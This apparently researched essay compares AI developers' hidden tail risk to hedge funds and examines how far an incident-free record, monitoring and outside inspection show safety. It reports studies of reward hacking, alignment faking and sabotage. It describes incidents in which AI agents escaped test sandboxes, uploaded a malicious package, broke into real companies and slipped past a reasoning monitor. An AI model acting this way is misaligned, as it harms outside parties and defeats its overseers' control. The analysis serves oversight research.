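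This calculation is a basic case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea in a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The trait could not spread if no action showed it at the start.

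In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a formal framework for measuring these pressures and tested it on real models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors habits that work across many tasks. A habit of guessing what graders want can earn rewards on every test, unlike a trick that fools only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. If this conclusion is right, a developer who broadens training to do well on many benchmarks may also strengthen the habit of guessing what graders want.

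Such a model would also tend to do well on safety tests, since it would try to give the answers it expected the test to reward. A good safety score would then be much less useful for distinguishing a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only when it expects someone to grade it.

### Whether developers resemble option sellers

Buyers pay an option seller to bear tail risk, so Oz, the invented manager with no skill, would earn only the interest on his Treasury bills if he stopped selling calls. Nobody pays an AI developer for the chance that its model will cause a disaster. A model that solves a new and well-checked mathematics problem has also shown real ability, unlike Oz. But its score is almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous.

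A developer gains from tail risk only when the methods or omissions that raise its scores and revenue also raise that risk. One way to judge how often this happens is to ask what the developer would lose by removing the risk.

Training that encourages cheating seems to be a clear case. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and Wright, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to fake agreement with its training goals and cooperate with malicious actors, and it tried to sabotage the study's code.

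But a developer would lose little of value by removing this danger, since customers gain nothing from a score achieved by cheating. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic experiment: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training so that cheating no longer conflicts with them. It also describes an attempt to reproduce the result with open models, which consistently learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehavior only inconsistently.

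Some dangers are harder to separate from the ability that customers want. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker break in. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened the agent's usual restrictions to measure how dangerous its abilities were, not to sell a product. The incident is therefore poor evidence that developers take risks for revenue, but it does show that their decisions can harm a company that had no part in them.

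Developers can also save time by testing less. Suppose that skipping a long safety check earns a developer $1 billion in extra sales but adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the check is worth doing. But if the developer is worth $500 billion and can lose no more than that, its own expected loss from skipping the check is only $500 million, so it gains by skipping it. These figures are invented, but the same problem of limited liability makes penalties too weak for hedge fund managers and banks.

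The accident in this example would harm people who never agreed to the risk. Oz's investors misunderstood the risk, but they chose to invest and could lose no more than they had put in.

However, many kinds of carelessness lose customers. A company that pays for a coding agent does not want one that fakes screenshots, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days even though users in the trial had liked it. Revenue therefore gives developers a good reason to fix common faults that customers notice, but much less reason to prevent the faults that create tail risk, which are rare or mostly harm people other than customers.

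On this evidence, AI developers look more like Long-Term Capital Management than like Oz. They are skilled and may sincerely believe that their precautions are adequate, but a good record can hide how much could go wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a lender with a list of the fund's positions could have estimated its losses in a crash, while nobody has a similar way to calculate how much damage an AI system might do.

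### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading developers voluntarily slowed down in the second half of 2026, which one would not expect if they cared only about scores and revenue. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that this training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

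Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). It continued smaller-scale research but paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

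OpenAI's pause is easier to explain by self-interest, because it followed an incident and another escape could have badly harmed the company. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes the delay stronger evidence of restraint, though it may still help Anthropic's reputation with customers and governments.

Anthropic's six-week delay could put it at a serious disadvantage if its competitors keep going. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best model that anyone can download about three months behind the best closed models, so the delay is half of that lead. Competitors with closed models are even closer. A developer that slows down alone is like a fund manager who stays out of a popular trade and trails competitors until the trade collapses.

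The effect on safety may be much smaller than the cost. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They did not count anything Anthropic might learn or fix during the delay, although giving it time to do so was the delay's stated purpose.

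Both companies chose when to pause and can choose when to resume, much as Lehman Brothers could raise its own risk limits. The pauses are reasonable evidence that these developers will give up some speed for safety, but they don't show how much speed they would give up if a competitor were about to overtake them.

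## What an incident-free deployment record says about AI catastrophe

AI systems have not yet caused a catastrophe, and investors, governments and developers have to decide how much reassurance to take from that. People use the most popular models many millions of times a day, so the record looks far longer than a fund's ten calm years. But it may be missing serious harm that an AI agent did in a run nobody read, whereas everyone notices when a fund collapses.

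The record's value as evidence depends on how many uses it covers and how likely someone would have been to notice and record a harmful event. It also depends on how closely future uses will resemble past ones, and on whether small failures tend to come before large ones.

### Events that nobody notices

Suppose each use has a probability *p* of producing a harmful event, and the developer notices a fraction *d* of these events. The chance of noticing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, as for a fund's quiet years, gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/(*nd*).

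A developer might have logged one million agent runs with monitoring that catches 10% of harmful events and has caught none. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful events is then about 3/100,000, or one event in about 33,000 runs. At that rate, about 30 events would already have happened without anyone noticing, and the next 100 million runs would contain about 3,000 more.

| Detection probability | Upper limit after one million runs | Events this allows in the next 100 million |
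|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 333,000 | 300 |
| 10% | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 330 | 300,000 |

An average detection probability can mislead because some events are much easier to notice than others. If the monitoring catches 90% of clumsy misconduct but only 0.1% of misconduct that a model tries to hide, the same clean record allows about 330 clumsy events and 300,000 hidden ones in the next 100 million runs.

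A catastrophe would be so conspicuous that the probability of detecting it is close to 100%. Even so, a huge number of uses without one doesn't guarantee a low limit on the number expected next year. If next year brings as many uses as the whole record so far, that limit is (3/*n*) × *n* = 3, whether *n* is a million or a trillion. If next year brings ten times as many uses as the record, the limit is thirty. A large number of uses is informative mainly about harms common enough to count, so a developer who wants to learn about catastrophes from the record has to find smaller failures that would happen first.

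A developer can estimate its detection probability by planting known examples of misconduct in its logs and counting how many the monitoring flags. The estimate applies only to misconduct that resembles the planted examples, and only where the monitoring is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in monitoring from May 2025 to April 2026. Because the filters were off, a lack of blocked requests in those chats would not have been evidence that nobody had made a dangerous request.

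### Anthropic's argument for a low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies heavily on detection. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might, for instance, sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code to help a later model, or copy itself out of the company's control. The assessment covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal system called Model 2.

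In outline, the argument is that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misconduct but has noticed little, and that the risk is therefore low. The first step depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the checks the company relies on.

Anthropic then considers three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The company thinks severe misalignment that would appear in many situations is very unlikely, because its tests and monitoring would have had many chances to reveal it. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular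 situations, because its tests may never have included those situations.

How much a clean record should reassure an assessor depends heavily on how likely the company was to notice severe misalignment. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% belief that a model is severely misaligned, and assumes a harmless model would always have a clean record. A clean record lowers that belief to about 1% if the company had a 90% chance of noticing severe misalignment, but only to about 9% if it had a 10% chance.

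Anthropic's evidence that the models are bad at concealment is its finding that they do poorly at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that this evidence comes from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might hide them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that it may have underestimated these abilities, in which case many of its other claims would fail too.

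A model would probably have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, so monitoring would have many chances to catch it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of 30 attempts is 96%. But if the monitoring fails for the same reason every time, that chance is little higher than it would be for a single attempt.

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's claims, taken at face value, still implied a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown. The change reflects reduced confidence in the argument more than a new estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

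METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

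AI models' limited capabilities may not prevent a catastrophe for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Four break-ins and the search for them

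Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. These incidents were a real test of whether Anthropic would notice misconduct. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

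Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after being unable to abort its task.

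Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed any of this at the time. According to Mowshowitz, the company began looking through its old logs only after an agent escaped from a test at OpenAI. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of individual runs and found three of the incidents. Anthropic wanted to disclose them quickly and had an AI agent do the search, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR and found the January incident in them.

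Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first search found three of the four known incidents, which suggests a detection probability of 75%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The larger search found all four, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would do that one time in twenty. The larger search was also easier, because its designers already knew what such an incident looked like.

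The larger search is good evidence that break-ins like these were rare in Anthropic's logs. It provides much less evidence about misconduct that needs no internet connection, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, because that would not have met the first stage's criteria for flagging.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitoring would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

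Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, it attributed them to both poor operational security and the models' own conduct. By September it had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

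Detection therefore requires someone to notice an event and recognise how serious it is. Anthropic published its corrections and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also found no sign that the models had tried to conceal their actions or had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.

### Small failures before large ones

The incidents offer some support for the hope that small failures will warn of large ones. Anthropic had already seen milder versions of the same behavior. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without good reason. Anthropic had described such behavior in the documents it publishes with new models.

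But these signs did not show how far the models would go. Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

The models misbehaved far more often in some situations than in others. The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, in a British government test that deliberately gave it internet access. The two rates cover different models, tasks and degrees of harm, so the ratio between them means little. Still, someone who knew only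 the first rate would not have expected one as high as the second.

Warning signs of this kind should be most useful for detecting recklessness, since a reckless model makes small mistakes as well as large ones and does not hide them. A model that wanted to cause serious harm and understood that an early attempt would expose it would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so small failures would not come first. Nobody has found such a model in ordinary use, but we would expect the same if one existed and was good at waiting.

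### How a new model resets the record

Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model starts without a deployment record. Both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports count experience with earlier models as evidence about current ones. This is reasonable to the extent that the models are alike, but Anthropic warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

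Even a small chance of such a change can matter more than a long record. Suppose an old model's record puts the rate of some harmful event at no more than one in 30 million uses. An assessor is 80% sure that the new model behaves the same way, but thinks the rate could be as high as one in 10,000 if it doesn't. The overall chance could then be about one in 50,000 per use, almost all of it from the 20% chance that the new model behaves differently. Another 100 million incident-free uses of the old model would not help. The assessor needs data from use of the new model, or evidence about what changed in its training.

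Claude models did change, some for the worse and some for the better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by acting outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also looked like an outlier on tests of the specific faults behind the incidents, so its predecessors' records would have predicted its behavior poorly. The newer models may have improved less than these figures suggest, because they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this exercise.

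Models often suspect that someone is testing them, so good behavior in tests may not carry over to real use.

A model's record may also not apply once the same model is given more autonomy. A company that has used an agent to draft code for a year, with an engineer approving each change, has learned little about what the agent would do if it could change the company's systems without approval.

### Estimating behavior too rare to observe

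Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so they might calculate that a query has a one in a million chance of producing a particular harmful text.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the probability that a query will draw out bad behavior to predict what would happen when a model handled far more queries than anyone had tested. This probability is much higher for some queries than for others, so a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. They found that the highest probability in a set rises predictably with the size of the set.

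An invented example shows how the forecast works. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test queries has a one in a million chance of producing harmful text, or 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the highest probabilities will be:

| Queries | Highest probability of harmful text |
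|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But with a million users, someone might well send a query that has a one in 15 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The behaviors they forecast included helping users make dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power.

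The forecast assumes the test queries come from the same mixture as real ones, so it would not have predicted the 2026 break-ins from tests that contained no exercise of that kind. It also works best for short answers to a single query. The break-ins happened in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, in which each action changed what the model saw next, and it is hard to list every harmful sequence of actions in advance. People who want to misuse a model will also search for the worst queries instead of asking typical ones.

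Another method is importance sampling, in which researchers deliberately test dangerous inputs more often than they would normally occur, then correct the estimate to account for this. Suppose one input in a million triggers some behavior. A researcher who makes the triggering inputs a thousand times as common would expect 100 hits in 100,000 trials. Counting each hit as a thousandth of a hit recovers the true rate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small language models. It did better than extrapolating from the models' internal calculations, and both methods did better than random sampling. But the researcher has to know roughly where to look, and one who finds no triggers may have searched in the wrong place.

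After an incident or near miss, a developer can restart the model from the same point many times to see how else the run might have gone. Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. In most of the repeated runs the model kept attacking, so the good outcome had been partly luck, which no one could have learned from the original transcript alone. This method gives a much better estimate than one run, but only for situations that someone has already found.

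### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars once faced a similar shortage of evidence. American drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

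Companies have since put enough driverless cars on public roads to collect useful evidence. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison of its cars with human drivers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

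Human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a count of deaths alone would have shown very little. Waymo could reach a conclusion because lesser injuries are common enough to count. Crashes are also hard to hide, since they leave damaged cars and injured people, and American regulators require companies to report them. Waymo's record can be compared with that of human drivers on the same kinds of road. A car that rarely hits anything will probably also kill fewer people, because minor and fatal crashes have many of the same causes.

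Even this record would provide little evidence about a software fault that made every car in a city fail at once, just as an insurer's many policies provide little evidence about the next earthquake.

AI developers can use the same approach for some harms, such as bad medical advice or agents that delete files by mistake. For a catastrophe, the nearest equivalent to a minor crash is probably something like the break-ins, which Anthropic found in seven runs. Nobody yet knows whether to expect one catastrophe per thousand such incidents, one per billion, or none at all.

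### When a clean record is real evidence

A clean record can still refute strong claims about how badly AI systems behave. If a model did something severely harmful in one run out of a thousand, a million runs would produce about 1,000 such events, and monitoring that caught only 1% of them would find ten on average. If the events were independent, the chance of finding none would be about one in 22,000. Anthropic's conclusion that severe misalignment is unlikely to be widespread is therefore much better supported than its conclusion about misalignment limited to particular situations.

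The record also counts against people who expected disaster soon. Three years without a catastrophe are almost eight times as likely if the yearly chance of one is 1% as if it is 50%. But they are only 1.13 times as likely at 1% as at 5%, so the record barely helps settle a disagreement between people who both think a catastrophe is unlikely in any one year.

A clean record is most convincing when the model could have done serious harm, had many opportunities to do it, and worked under monitoring that had caught deliberately hidden misconduct in earlier trials. Future uses also have to be similar to past ones. A developer can meet these conditions more closely by giving a model new powers gradually and measuring how it uses each one before adding the next.

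If METR's explanation for the low risk is right, the models of July 2026 mostly did not meet the first condition. An agent that could not have caused a catastrophe would have a catastrophe-free record even if it were untrustworthy.

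## Inspecting the process instead of the results

Foster and Young expected reforms to managers' pay to fail unless investors could also see their positions and strategies. Seeing positions alone may not be enough, since Lo's second fund could disclose every share it held without revealing the risk in its rule for buying more. Few hedge funds will show investors their positions or strategies. Regulators can legally require both, so most of the evidence on what inspection achieves comes from the banks and funds they oversee.

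### Reports, stress tests and resident supervisors

A position report lists what a fund owns and owes. A regulator who collects such reports from many funds can add them up, which no single lender to LTCM or Archegos could do, and can see when funds that seem unrelated hold the same trade.

A stress test can then revalue those positions at prices that have not occurred. Suppose a fund with $100 million sells puts on 5 million units of a share index that stands at 100. The strike price is 80 and each put brings in $1, so the fund earns 5% in a calm year. If the index ended the year at 70, the fund would owe $50 million. At 60 it would owe $100 million, nearly everything it has. Anyone who has the contracts can work this out on the first day. But a test of a 20% fall would show no loss when the puts expired.

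Resident supervisors are regulators' staff who work inside a large bank all year, reading its internal papers and questioning its employees. They can learn things that don't appear on any form, such as whether traders ignore the head of risk. They also have legal authority, and can press a bank to raise capital or stop it from expanding.

### What Form PF leaves out

Since the 2008 crisis, many American hedge fund managers have had to report their funds' risks to regulators on the confidential Form PF. In *Form PF and Hedge Funds*, Flood and Monin (2016), working at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, asked how much the risk of two funds could differ if their forms were identical.

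Flood and Monin did not need the confidential reports, because the blank form is public. They created many imaginary funds that held shares and sold straddles. A straddle combines a put and a call on the same share with the same strike price, so the seller keeps the fees if the share price barely moves and loses money if it moves far in either direction. They adjusted the size of each holding until every fund would have filled in the form the same way. Then they measured each fund's risk directly and compared the riskiest fund with the median one.

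| Funds with identical forms | Highest risk compared with the median |
|---|---|
| Shares only, value at risk not reported | 2.39 times |
| Shares and options, value at risk not reported | 6.35 times |
| Shares and options, value at risk reported | 1.42 times |

A regulator could therefore receive identical forms from two funds even if one was more than six times as risky as the other. Adding the fund's value at risk to the form removed most of that difference. These results come from a simulation of what the form allows, so they don't show how real funds behave. Flood and Monin also measured risk by value at risk and by the average loss on days when losses exceeded it. Two funds could match closely on both measures and still fare very differently in a crash more severe than any in the data.

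### Whether supervision reduces risk

Regulators often watch a bank closely because it already worried them, so simply comparing closely watched banks with others would be misleading. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to those worries.

In 1983, the federal office that supervised savings and loan associations (a type of mortgage lender) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it. The rules stayed the same, but for a time far fewer people were checking that lenders followed them. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that lenders in those states took more risk as a result, and that their failures were more costly. The added risk is easier to attribute to the move than the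 cost of the failures is, because lenders took it on before oil and property prices collapsed in Texas.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts gives extra attention to its own largest banks, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more of the supervisors' time than a bank of the same size in a district with many larger banks. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly, but they grew just as fast and were just as profitable. The finding about downturns is the most relevant to tail risk, because an option seller would also report steady results in calm years.

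Stress tests also seem to have changed how banks lend. The Federal Reserve began testing the largest American banks in 2009. In *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (2018), Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that the tested banks cut their lending, especially to riskier borrowers. That makes the banks safer, but some of those borrowers would have repaid.

The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also underwent stress tests, and their regulator still considered their capital adequate shortly before the government had to take them over in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had left its model unchanged for years and assumed too small a fall in house prices.

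On-site supervisors can also miss a large position. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded in London. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its main American supervisor, had about 65 examiners at the bank. Early that year, the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the portfolio's measured value at risk. Supervision appears to make banks safer on average, but that gives little assurance about any particular bank.

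### METR inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

The arrangement began in October with METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly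 whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration.

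Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

Even limited access revealed things outsiders could not have known. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that it did.

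Access also showed how much Anthropic's public wording had left out. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have assumed a smaller speedup.

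Other inspections have found plainer faults. In the spring, METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Both exercises revealed previously unreported weaknesses. Stress tests like these are more useful than counting how rarely the monitors had raised an alarm.

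Some faults would be easy to find if anyone looked. A routine check would have caught the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that The Next Web described, but testing the model itself would not have.

The public has to take much of METR's November assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable worry because faster competitors would also add to the danger. But the redactions make METR itself an opaque agent of the public, since readers who cannot see the evidence have to judge it by its reputation, much as LTCM's lenders judged the partners.

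### The dispute over independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be very expensive. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

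The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. American bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they can act on them, while METR can only publish. The number of staff matters less when they study one well-chosen question, as in the November study. But 65 examiners at JPMorgan missed a position worth billions, so six people could not follow everything Anthropic does.

The evidence on inspectors' independence is mixed. METR has publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's risk reports more than once, even when it agreed with the conclusions. One would not expect that from a captive inspector, but outsiders cannot tell what METR decided not to criticise. National banks also pay for their supervision through fees, but they cannot withhold those fees if they dislike a finding.

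An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are hired and checked can affect what they report. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial in which some plants instead had auditors assigned to them at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system reported far more honestly, and the plants they visited cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so an auditor's bias would be harder to catch at an AI company.

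Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has since proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a law requiring risk assessments, auditing and embedded evaluators. Under such a law the company could no longer end the inspection, though it would still matter who chose the inspectors.

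### Safety cases and the promised auditors

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, unlike at UBS, where risk staff would have had to prove that the super-senior slices were dangerous.

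Safety cases have a long history in engineering, and some have failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had let the type's roughly thirty years of successful flying substitute for inspection.

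In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may be in place a month before they have an agreed standard to apply.

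Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements, but AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence so that researchers could argue over it and develop standards. That proposal conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for the redactions.

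### Disclosure without understanding

Once a fund has disclosed its trading book, an inspector can choose a scenario and calculate what the positions would be worth. A trained AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. Even with all the weights, an inspector would not know what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried. Outsiders had the Olmo 3 model itself, for instance, but still had to run an experiment to find out whether training had taught it to follow its grader.

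Inspectors can run a model through simulated emergencies, as METR and the developers do. But they cannot list every situation it will meet. The model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently, whereas an option's value does not depend on whether anyone is checking.

Inspection can fail in finance too. UBS had full records of its super-senior slices and still misjudged them. But anyone who asked what would happen if house prices fell across the whole country could estimate the answer from the loans, and there is no such calculation for an AI model.

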